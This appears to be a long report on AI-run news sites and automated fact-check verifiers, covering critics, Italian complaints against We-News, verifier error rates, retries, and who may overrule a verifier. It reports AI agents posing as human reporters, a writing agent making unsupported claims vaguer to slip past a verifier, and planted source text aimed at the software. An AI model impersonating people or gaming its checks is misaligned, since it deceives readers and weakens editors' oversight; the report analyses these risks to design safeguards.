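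Critics also object to the quality of the writing. Gizmodo compares RuntimeWire to fast food, and WIRED found its stories flat. Diakopoulos doubts that mainstream journalists would give up control over wording and framing, which they use to keep stories accurate and legally safe. Merket accepts that some readers wanted more analysis of the OpenAI disclosure, but says his model is to publish the verified core quickly and then keep investigating. He has conceded from the start that his system can "out-publish" a newsroom but not out-report one. By August, the outlet was advertising for a contract writer.

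An outsider may find it hard to tell a careful sorting policy from one that exists only on paper. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore reports on The Wire by Acutus, a site whose AI agents sought interviews while posing as human reporters. Data in the site's feed described a five-step editorial review that included one step for a person, but the median time for all five steps was 44 seconds.

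### The complaints against We-News

The most determined opposition to publishing without journalists has come from Italy, over a site called We-News. The site looks like an ordinary online newspaper, with breaking news and regular sections, but its bylines belong to "editorial AI agents". On 15 July 2026 the Order of Journalists, which keeps the country's professional register, complained to the communications regulator AGCOM and the justice ministry. Grasso (2026), in *Niente direttore, niente contratti, solo IA*, reports that the Order asked the authorities to consider a precautionary seizure of the site. Italy's national journalists' union filed its own complaint the same day.

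According to La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* (2026), the Order accepts AI for research, transcription, document analysis and even drafts, but objects to removing the journalist who checks the sources, selects the news and accepts civil, criminal and professional responsibility for the result. It argues that news has constitutional importance, so nobody should delegate it entirely to algorithms that have no legal responsibility. The union adds that automated sites make it harder for citizens to tell professional journalism from generated content.

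Observers disagreed about how deceptive We-News was. Grasso thought that the phrase "editorial AI agents" never made the nature of the authors explicit. Fanpage.it's *Il caso del giornale senza giornalisti, dietro c'è solo un'intelligenza artificiale* found it immediately clear that AI had made everything. But according to the author page of the site's weather agent, the official bulletins behind its articles were "verified under the supervision of the newsroom". If We-News has no human newsroom, that claim is worse than saying nothing, because it invites readers to trust a check that no person makes.

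Fanpage.it easily found errors on the site. It also concluded that a story about a man found dead in Corsico, near Milan, seemed to be a rewrite of an article in the newspaper Il Giorno. An agent that specialised in court reporting had written the story. Redazione Zero's charter would have excluded it, which is one reason not to treat the two sites as the same experiment.

Salmeri's account to Kahn contains an answer to the Order's main point, although the complaints were not about Redazione Zero. He said that the system makes the decisions and he bears the consequences. Readers know who he is, what rules he has set and where to send a challenge. We-News named a publisher and a director, but Fanpage.it could find little about the director and could not confirm a possible match on LinkedIn.

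Salmeri's answer meets the demand for a responsible person better than the demand for a journalist's judgement. He accepts responsibility for an article without having checked its sources or chosen its subject, but the Order regards those tasks as part of the responsibility. Salmeri thinks a publisher can give them to software, as long as the publisher limits what it may cover and answers for its mistakes.

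## How much an automated fact-check catches

The verifier is the last chance to stop an error in any item that nobody reads before publication. An editor who reads only the risky items depends on the verifier for all the others. A verifier that works claim by claim can let errors through at every step: splitting the draft into claims, finding evidence, judging whether the evidence supports each claim, and combining those judgements into a pass or a hold.

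### From a draft to a decision

The Harnby draft might say, "The council voted 21–17 to cut the tax rise to 3.9 per cent." A verifier could split this into a vote count and a tax rate and find both correct. But members cast those votes on the whole budget, so the sentence is still wrong. The verifier would catch the mistake only if it also checked the claim that the vote was on the tax rise. Splitting a draft into claims doesn't help with omissions. If the council paid for the lower rise by closing the swimming pool and the draft doesn't mention it, there is no claim about the pool to check.

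Next, the verifier needs evidence beyond the writing agent's own documents, which may be out of date, as the Harnby budget papers were. A wider search may find a better source or another outdated one. *CAAFC* (2026) tested a fact-checking system with several underlying models and found that a fairly small model did about as well as much larger ones. It suggests that the quality and dates of the evidence matter more than the model's size.

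Some claims have no document to check them against. If a draft says that a councillor plans to resign over the budget, somebody may have to phone the councillor. At a conference covered in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, who runs a Nigerian newsroom, made a related point about places with poor public records: "AI cannot give you data that is not already available."

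The institute also had to correct its write-up because it had attributed a genuine quotation from Kevin-Alerechi to Ryan McNeill of Reuters. A program that only searched a transcript for the words would have passed the quotation. Context is even harder to check. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, interviewed four professional fact-checkers, one of whom warned that AI may not distinguish what someone said from what the person meant.

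A verifier can accept an unrelated passage as evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" and replaced the real evidence with unrelated passages. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two agents quoted it as refuting the claim, a third agreed, and ordinary software confirmed that the quotation was genuine. The system then declared the claim refuted.

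The software that combines the judgements can make mistakes of its own. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim about the American holiday Labor Day. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule then changed it to "not enough information". A newsroom gate would probably have held the draft, as it should, but an editor would have seen the wrong reason for the hold.

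### Error rates in published tests

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a verifier that combines answers from three language models made by different companies. They ran it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. They sell the verifier, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

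On average across the datasets, the verifier caught 77 per cent of unsupported claims and accepted 82 per cent of supported ones. Working alone, two of its three models each caught about 66 per cent of unsupported claims and accepted about 89 per cent of supported ones. The results varied widely among the datasets closest to a newsroom's work. The single model in this table is the better of those two models.

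| Source material | Unsupported claims in the test | Caught by the three-model verifier | Caught by a single model | Supported claims the three-model verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 57 | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| Broadcast interviews | 172 | 58% | 47% | 91% |
| Council meetings | 150 | 73% | 65% | 88% |

On news articles, the three-model verifier missed 24 of 57 unsupported claims. With so few cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 70 per cent. Each "claim" in the dataset is a summary of several sentences. Most of the summaries are accurate, and the unsupported ones are usually right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. The verifier did better than the single model partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time, which is a good reason to split drafts into claims.

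Simple rules may reject more supported claims than expected. One rule in the verifier compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. A rule like this might hold back a Harnby draft that gave a rise of £5 a month as £60 a year.

Newsrooms publish articles rather than single claims, so a verifier's accuracy on single claims does not show how well it screens what they publish. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of sound claims and catches 60 per cent of false ones, and the gate holds an article if any claim fails. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the gate will hold 40 per cent of ten-claim articles that are entirely sound and 75 per cent of those with one false claim. The second figure is higher than the 60 per cent catch rate because in one in five of these holds the verifier has flagged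 only sound claims. An editor who checks just the flagged claims will then release the article with its error intact.

LLM-AggreFact supplies the right document with each claim, so it doesn't test whether a verifier can find evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of searching by testing one small open model on 293 claims. Its accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower when it searched full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, than when it worked with small sets of relevant evidence. More elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found a similar gap. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when models received evidence chosen by human annotators instead of documents they had retrieved. Its error analysis also found that some apparent mistakes came from faulty or debatable labels, so benchmark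 scores are also inexact.

Larger models do not always make better verifiers. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study of supplied evidence, the models judged 300 real-world claims from fact-checking organisations. The smallest model, from the Qwen 3.5 family, was right on 186. A Qwen model three times its size was right on only 156, mainly because it answered "not enough information" far more often. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model did not confirm the claim, although the fact-checkers had accepted it.

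A newsroom might welcome that caution when a claim concerns a criminal conviction, but in routine coverage it would mean more false holds. When the four models in this study reached a decision, they were right 72 to 81 per cent of the time. All four were open models that ran on a single machine with extended reasoning switched off, so the best commercial systems may do better.

### A thousand drafts and a second verifier

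Suppose a site's agents write 1,000 drafts and 100 contain a material error, which is a plausible proportion. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the software company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported claims when summarising a supplied document. For the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, the rate ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them. Not every unsupported detail would be material, but newer models evidently still need checking.

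Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the verifier holds 80 per cent of the faulty drafts and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It holds 170 drafts, of which 90 are sound, and passes 830, of which 20 (2.4 per cent) are faulty. The verifier has caught most of the faulty drafts, but an editor who opens a held draft is slightly more likely to find a sound story than a faulty one.

A newsroom could catch more faulty drafts by adding a second verifier that also catches 80 per cent of them. If its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, it will catch 16 of the 20 faulty drafts that the first missed and leave 4. If it instead misses 60 per cent of those 20, it will leave 12. Its overall catch rate would still be 80 per cent if it missed only 8 of the 80 that the first verifier caught. A newsroom therefore can't work out how well the pair performs from their separate catch rates. The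 second verifier will also wrongly hold more sound drafts, up to 81 if it holds a tenth of those that reach it.

Plenty of evidence shows that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent on those questions, while the best single model scored 91 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

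Those tasks aren't news verification, but Pavlíček and colleagues found much the same when models checked claims. The larger Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size, which come from different companies, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models, which differ in size, made less similar errors. An outlet can't assume that verifiers from different suppliers are independent.

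The figure of 115 overstates the danger to readers, because about four in five of the larger Qwen model's errors were failures to reach a decision, and a cautious gate would hold a draft if the verifier could not decide. Two verifiers that both often fail to decide would hold many of the same sound drafts, which is a nuisance but does not mislead anyone. To measure the danger to readers, a newsroom would need to count the false passes the two verifiers share.

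Combining models can still help. On news articles, the three-model verifier caught 33 unsupported claims, while two of its models caught 21 and 19 on their own. But on a sample of 2,992 claims from all the datasets, the third model alone caught 79.5 per cent of unsupported claims and the combination caught 77.5 per cent. The combination accepted more of the supported claims, and Hobbs and Hinson found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the two.

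Running the same verifier several times is a weaker remedy. If it misses 20 per cent of errors, three independent checks should miss fewer than 1 per cent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows mathematically why the gains may be much smaller when some errors are harder to spot than others. A verifier that reads the Harnby budget papers three times will find the same outdated figure of 4.9 per cent each time. Giving a second verifier the meeting video would probably help more than giving another model the same papers.

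Multi-agent systems also fail because their checks are missing or inadequate. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), researchers classified such failures in a scheme called MAST, which covers 1,642 records of multi-agent runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to investigative agents. Verification problems made up 23.5 per cent of the failures, including approving a wrong result (9.1 per cent) and checking only part of a result or none of it (8.2 per cent). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In a newsroom, a retrieval agent's note that "the council confirmed the figure" could reach publication the same way if no later agent looked for the confirmation.

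### Retrying until a draft passes

Many pipelines could send a held draft back to the writing agent with the verifier's objections. This can save a good story, but it can also give a faulty draft more chances to pass.

In the 1,000-draft example, suppose the writing agent revises each held draft until it passes. Each revision of a faulty draft has an even chance of removing the error, and the verifier catches 80 per cent of the errors that remain, independently each time. Of the 80 faulty drafts first held, about 67 are corrected and 13 pass with their errors. If revision never spoils a sound draft, the site publishes all 1,000 drafts, about 33 of them wrong, and no held drafts remain for an editor to examine. Without retries, it would have published 830 drafts, 20 of them wrong.

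The real result could be worse because the writing agent can learn from the verifier's objections. Suppose the verifier finds no source for the sentence "The council leader called the rise unavoidable." The agent could delete the sentence or change it to "Many in Harnby saw the rise as unavoidable." The new version is no better supported, but it is vaguer and harder to refute. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) explains that a system that adapts to a verifier that takes little compute can find the verifier's weaknesses, so wrong answers that pass may accumulate.

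The measured effect of retries is less clear. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) let two small models retry tasks until their answers passed a preliminary check, then applied stricter final tests. For one model, 17 of the 54 first answers that passed the check failed the final tests, or 31 per cent. With retries included, 25 of 69 failed, or 36 per cent. For the other model, the share was about 18 per cent with or without retries. Most of the false passes in this experiment happened on the first attempt. These were not news tasks, however, and writing a vague sentence may be an easier way to pass a news verifier than any method those models had.

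Retries may also fix less than an operator expects, because a second attempt can break a correct answer. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer with a new attempt produced only 8 more correct answers out of 1,319. Higher scores from the verifier don't prove that the work improved, either. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an AI judge's average score for patent drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds of revision using its feedback, while general revision without the feedback reached 6.33. The paper warns that professionals may not see the same improvement.

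A newsroom can limit the number of retries and then send the draft to a person. It can also keep every version, so that the person can see whether the agent corrected the disputed claim or only made it vaguer.

### When the source material misleads both agents

Someone who wants an outlet to publish a false story may plant it where the pipeline looks for news. If the writing agent and the verifier both rely on that material, the draft will match the verifier's source and pass. The material could also contain text meant to influence the software.

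*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives some idea of how much false background material can mislead a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45 per cent of 500 questions correctly with no background material and 33 per cent with plausible but false material. The effect is not universal, since Llama 3.1 8B, an older and weaker model, did slightly better with the false material than with none. The experiment did not include a separate verifier.

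Checking against independently chosen sources is a sensible defence, but it weakens once other sites have copied the false story. An outlet can also mislead itself without outside interference. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, compares the harm from its own verifier's mistakes to an attack that corrupts an agent's memory. Similarly, a news site that searches its own archive for evidence could confirm a new draft using an error it missed in an earlier story.

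### The case for automated checks

An imperfect verifier can still prevent a lot of harm. In the 1,000-draft example, a site would print 100 faulty stories if it published everything unchecked, and 20 if it used the verifier. Even if the verifier caught only 58 per cent of faulty stories, as the three-model verifier did with unsupported claims about news articles, it would stop 58 of the 100.

Software can also check every claim in every draft. Hobbs and Hinson argue that a safeguard that relies on a tired person remembering to check will not work at scale. At their own company, an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with an appeal decision that he had written about but never litigated. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before the message went out. Their verifier flagged it later. Hobbs and Hinson have a product to sell, but an editor could plausibly miss the same mistake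 in the thirtieth draft of the day.

An automated verifier can be inconsistent. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the same model about each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. For 8 per cent of claims, either a single reading or the majority of the five was correct, but not both. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also found that the arrangement of evidence affects accuracy. An operator should therefore save the exact input along with the verdict.

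A record of the claim, the passage and the reason for the verdict lets an editor decide more quickly whether the verifier was right, but it can't guarantee that the claim is true. Lin, El and colleagues (2026) say in *Data Journalist Agent* that the links between claims and evidence in their research system establish traceability rather than factual correctness.

Automated checks could also show editors which claims least need their attention. In the *GauntletScore* test, two of the models were both highly confident that 5,911 claims had support, and 98.7 per cent of those claims did, compared with about 78 per cent of all claims in the test. But these were only a fifth of the claims, and a newsroom would have to confirm the result on its own material.

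### A test on a newsroom's own drafts

None of these studies measured how many material errors a verifier misses in the drafts of a working news site. An outlet could find out by having experienced journalists check a random sample of its drafts, both passed and held, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The journalists would need the original sources and time to make phone calls. They should also look for omissions, which a list of the draft's claims would not reveal.

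The sample has to be fairly large. If 2.4 per cent of passed drafts are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about five faulty ones, and a count that small could fit a true rate anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent. An outlet could get more cases with little effort by adding known errors to sound drafts. These may be easier to spot than natural errors, so it should report the two catch rates separately.

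If the pipeline allows retries, the journalists should check both the first attempts and the versions that finally passed. If the pipeline uses two verifiers, the outlet should count the errors that both missed. It should also count each type of error separately, since a verifier that catches wrong tax rates may still pass misleading headlines.

Hegazy and colleagues offer a way to use such results. Their method uses past runs with known answers to set a threshold for accepting new ones, keeping the expected share of wrong acceptances below a chosen limit. They tested it on simulated data and protein designs. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the old ones, so a threshold based on quiet weeks of council news might not hold on election night. A new model or set of sources would also be a reason to repeat the test.

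## Who may overrule the automated fact-check

Even after a newsroom has measured its verifier's error rates, the verifier will hold some sound stories and pass some faulty ones, so somebody needs the power to overrule it. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 records on AI and journalism, defines editorial authority in a way that can help decide who that should be. Under its definition, editorial authority combines decision rights (the power to choose what gets published), epistemic warrant (having one's claims to knowledge accepted by others as legitimate) and responsibility (having to answer for the result).

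In the Harnby budget example, the verifier held an accurate story because it had the outdated budget papers but not the video of the meeting. Whoever can release the draft in the publishing system has the decision right. A reporter who watched the video has the warrant, if colleagues trust the reporter's account of it more than the verifier's score. The person who must explain a wrong figure to residents has the responsibility. A desk editor who watches the video, releases the story and deals with any complaints has all three.

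Things can go wrong when the knowledge to judge a claim, the power to release the story, and the responsibility for its release belong to different people. A reporter who knows the figure is right but can't release the story has to wait until someone with that power believes her. An engineer who releases it because the queue is too long would have released a false story for the same reason. An editor-in-chief who has to answer for a release she knew nothing about can do little more than apologise.

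The Washington Post had a dispute of this kind in December 2025, when it launched AI-generated podcasts tailored to each listener. Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68 and 84 per cent of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. Testers were told to fail a script if in doubt, so some of these scripts may have had only minor faults. But the company's review concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to improve the results much. The product review team still recommended releasing the podcasts with a label warning of possible errors.

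Staff then found misattributed and invented quotations in the podcasts. Karen Pensiero, the paper's head of standards, told colleagues that the mistakes were "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the paper to withdraw the tool immediately. According to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, the Post planned to continue because the product was still in beta. The journalists knew most about the errors and had their reputations at stake, but the Post followed the product side's recommendation.

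Giving a checker more power would not always help. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz investigated Rolling Stone's 2014 article about a rape at the University of Virginia, which the magazine later retracted. They did not name the fact-checker because she was a junior employee without ultimate decision-making authority. According to their report in Columbia Journalism Review, she had spent more than four hours on the phone with the main source and had no doubts, although the magazine had not verified that a man central to the account existed. Even if she had been able to stop the article, she would have had no reason to do so without independent evidence.

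Sorrentino and colleagues argue that AI further separates the three parts of authority, as journalists come to defer to fluent output while technical staff and outside suppliers make more of the decisions that shape it. They also describe a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible for a text they didn't write, especially if the software gives a plausible explanation for it. They are interpreting other people's research and acknowledge that another team might have organised it differently. Their argument doesn't establish how often editors defer to a verifier, but it is a good reason for a newsroom to decide in advance who may overrule one.

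### Six possible owners

The table compares the candidates as they would probably be placed in a medium-sized newsroom.

| Possible owner | Knowledge | Incentive | Availability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | May have attended the event or spoken to the source | Wants the story out and may defend a mistake | Good while working on the story | Has a byline and a reputation |
| Desk editor | Knows the subject and can question the reporter | Needs to publish enough, quickly | Good by day, uneven at night | Answers to senior editors for the desk |
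| Standards editor | Knows the rules and past complaints, but less about this story | Gets more blame for errors than for delays | Often one person in office hours | Answers for the outlet's standards |
| Engineer | Knows how the score works and when it fails | Wants a short queue and a system that keeps running | Often on call | Seldom deals with readers |
| Vendor | Knows the product but not the town | Wants few complaints about false holds | Depends on the contract | Answers to the customer |
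| Another agent | Has only the evidence it receives | Follows its instructions | Constant | None of its own |

A reporter often has the best evidence for releasing a held story, but she shouldn't release her own story alone. If she misheard the amendment at the Harnby meeting, she would repeat the mistake when she overruled the verifier. She can give her recording to an editor, who listens to it and decides. Many pipelines have no reporter on the story, so somebody has to find the evidence before anyone can sensibly release the story.

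The desk editor is the best default owner for routine releases, being close enough to the story to judge it and senior enough to answer for it. However, Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that managers at this level were already "super packed". The BBC's model for editorial decisions, which James Fletcher wants to extend to AI, might limit the burden. He said thousands of BBC staff make these decisions every day, mostly by themselves, and go to a central team when they need support. In a smaller newsroom, the standards editor could act as the central team and see only the difficult holds.

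Standards editors make good second readers for an accusation against a named person. They are less suited to making every release decision, because they get little credit for a true story that comes out on time and may hold too much back. Judging by the Post's podcasts, the job also needs an explicit power to stop a product, since a single faulty feature can generate thousands of faulty items.

Engineers shouldn't release individual stories, for the reason the Harnby queue illustrates, but they need the power to stop the whole pipeline. If the verifier starts returning the same score for every draft, the engineer will probably notice first and shouldn't have to find an editor before switching off publication. Engineers also affect which stories are released when they set the verifier's threshold. Sorrentino and colleagues note that journalists often leave responsibility for AI to technical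 or legal teams. In this case, that would leave an editorial decision to someone who may not see it as one. An editor could instead decide how many false passes the outlet will tolerate, and the engineer could find the threshold that meets this limit.

A vendor should not decide on individual items, but an update to its verifier can change which ones the newsroom publishes. Factchequeado, a fact-checking outlet for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated with its chatbot supplier for regular automated tests and also runs its own evaluation every two weeks. A newsroom could do the same for a verifier. Sorrentino and colleagues warn that small outlets usually have less bargaining power. Factchequeado may have had an unusually strong position because its supplier is the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish organisation that helped found Factchequeado.

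Another agent is available all night and can reasonably stop items. Letting it release them is harder to justify, because it may share the verifier's blind spots and nobody can question it afterwards. But it can still help get a sound story passed by adding evidence instead of overruling the verifier. If it finds the Harnby video and adds the recording to the evidence, and the verifier then passes the draft, the second verdict is better because it rests on better evidence. An editor should usually try this before an override too.

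A person needs to know much less to stop an item that passed the automated fact-check than to release one that it held. A photographer who was at the meeting may know only that the vote was not unanimous, though the draft says it was. That is enough to stop the draft, but not to vouch for the rest of it.

### Overrides that nobody records

When an editor releases a held item through the publishing system, the system normally records the editor's name and the time. The item can also reach readers through other actions that record neither.

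Lowering the threshold is the easiest override to overlook. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced the number held from 28 to 11, releasing 17 drafts, 2 of them faulty. An editor who released those drafts by hand would create 17 log entries, but an engineer who lowers the threshold only changes one number in a settings file.

A new prompt can have a larger effect. Suppose somebody changes the verifier's instructions so that a source no longer has to state a claim, only be consistent with it. The Harnby budget papers don't mention the council leader's views on the swimming pool, so the verifier might now pass a sentence saying that she wants to close it.

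An editor can also rerun the check on an unchanged draft in the hope that it will pass. Suppose the verifier catches 80 per cent of faulty drafts and its answers vary independently from one run to the next. If an editor reruns the check up to three times on each of 80 faulty drafts and accepts the first pass, about 39 will get through. Real verifiers repeat many of their verdicts, so the true number would probably be lower. But a log that keeps only the latest verdict would show all of these drafts as passed.

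A timeout can overrule the fact-check without anyone acting. An operator may have set held drafts to publish if nobody responds within an hour, perhaps to stop the queue from growing. In the 1,000-draft example, the verifier holds 170 drafts, 80 of them faulty, and passes another 20 faulty ones. If a quarter of the held drafts arrive at night and the timeout publishes them, about 20 more faulty drafts reach readers without anyone having judged them fit to publish. This doubles the number of faulty drafts published.

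Edits made after the check are harder to classify as overrides. A sub-editor might shorten "cut the planned rise to 3.9 per cent" to "cut tax by 3.9 per cent" to fit a headline. The sub-editor did not mean to overrule the check, but the verdict applied only to the earlier wording. The system should rerun the check whenever the text changes, as Carrier Atlas does for quotations.

An outlet can also publish by a route that has no gate. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025), the union's account of a case it won, describes AI summaries that the US outlet Politico put on its homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. According to the union, the arbitrator found that Politico had posted the summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, and had not corrected them despite factual errors. Roush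 reported the union's earlier allegation that errors were "quietly removed". Both could be true if somebody deleted the wording without publishing a correction, which would have left readers with no record of the change.

Politico's management argued that the tools were experiments to which the normal editorial standards did not apply (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). This argument has some force for a test that only staff can see. It is much weaker for summaries on the homepage, because readers who believe a false statement are misled whether or not it came from an experiment. The arbitrator was interpreting a labour contract, so the ruling does not set a general standard for accuracy. NewsGuild later announced that Politico had agreed to shut down a second tool from the case, which wrote reports for subscribers, and not to revive the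 summaries.

A newsroom could identify most hidden overrides by checking whether the gate would now release a draft it would have held the day before, even though neither the draft nor the evidence has improved. Such a change may be sensible, for example if a threshold is lowered because the verifier is holding too many sound stories. But a named editor should approve the change, after running the new version of the gate on old drafts with known errors and reviewing those it would now release.

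### What drug alerts suggest about false alarms

The damage from recorded overrides depends on how carefully people make them. Suppose the editor in the 1,000-draft example correctly releases all 90 sound drafts that the verifier held, but also wrongly releases a tenth of the 80 faulty ones. This adds 8 errors to the 20 that the verifier missed. About 8 per cent of the drafts the editor released are wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent of those the verifier passed. An outlet with time to recheck only some of its published items should therefore start with the ones someone released from a hold.

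A tenth may be optimistic. Hospital software has long interrupted people with warnings, many of them unhelpful. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of them (confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7 per cent). The review is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

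An editor who released 80 per cent of the 170 held drafts would release 136. Only 90 of the held drafts are sound, so at least 46 of those releases would be mistakes. An editor who ignored the content would make 64 mistakes on average. But even a perfect editor would release 53 per cent of the held drafts, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that editors are careless.

The medical studies have the same difficulty. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. A third of the time they gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", which reveals little about whether they had read the warning or followed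 up with the patient. In another 27 per cent of cases they said they would adjust the dose as recommended, so some of the recorded overrides came from doctors who meant to follow the advice.

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead people to dismiss useful ones too. Some evidence supports this. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't establish that the number of alerts caused these differences.

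Doctors also seem to distinguish between alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning about common painkillers, targeted at patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37 per cent of these alerts overall, but 60 per cent when the patient had taken such painkillers before, which implies about 4 per cent for the other patients. That gap looks more like the result of judgement about the patient than of exhaustion, though the judgement may sometimes have been wrong.

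Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They propose looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A newsroom could do the same by recording what share of rightly held drafts its editors keep on hold in the first month, then measuring again later. If the share falls from 95 to 75 per cent while the verifier and the mix of stories stay the same, the editors have probably stopped reading the warnings properly.

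Some of the medical evidence doesn't carry over, so the figure of 80 per cent isn't a forecast for newsrooms. Many drug interactions are real but manageable, and a doctor who receives an alert is reviewing her own decision with the patient's history to hand. An editor is usually reviewing a hold on a machine's draft, and an unsupported claim is still a problem even if the editor has seen it before. A doctor can also monitor the patient and change the treatment later, but an editor can't monitor what each reader has done with a false tax rate. If a doctor dismisses a drug alert, the prescription goes ahead, whereas a held draft that an editor ignores stays unpublished unless there is a timeout.

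Alerts can also be useful even when people override many of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts, although most of the studies did not meet their quality criteria. One trial, of an alert that was very hard to override, had to end early. The alert was intended to stop doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic, but it delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it or led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake. An automated fact-check that nobody can override can also do harm, and the harm is likely to be greatest in an emergency.

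### A proposed rule

The following rule is a proposal. It draws on the evidence above, but it would need a trial in a working newsroom.

1. Each class of risk has a named owner and a named deputy, and only they may release a held item in that class.
2. Whoever releases an item records which claim the verifier flagged, what evidence settles the matter and who examined that evidence.
3. Releasing a sensitive item, such as an accusation against a named person, also requires the agreement of a second person.
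4. Anyone on the staff may stop an item, and the stop lasts until the owner lifts it and records why.
5. If nobody answers, the item stays on hold.

The classes need examples as well as names. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, links frequent overrides to confusion about which ones the rules allow. "Sensitive" is therefore too vague by itself. A list of examples might include criminal allegations, children, deaths and any claim that could make people take or stop taking medicine. Holds should also go straight to the person responsible for them. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described fatigue from alerts that came at the wrong moment or didn't fit their role. A sports editor would probably react the same way to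 a hold on a planning story.

The written reason has to be specific enough for someone else to test. "Checked, fine" is too vague. A useful entry for the Harnby story would say that the verifier had compared 3.9 per cent with outdated budget papers, and give the point in the video where the amendment passed. The log should store this reason with the exact text, the evidence the verifier had, its verdict and the time of the release. It should also keep earlier verdicts so nobody can hide a failed check by running another one.

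Writing down a reason for an override won't necessarily make people reconsider. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital where software and pharmacists review prescriptions. The hospital intercepted 3 per cent of flagged prescriptions when doctors had recorded a reason for keeping them, compared with 41 per cent when they had not. The doctors who gave reasons may usually have been right, but they may also have found it easy to write something and carry on. In a newsroom, the reason is mainly useful to whoever checks the decision later.

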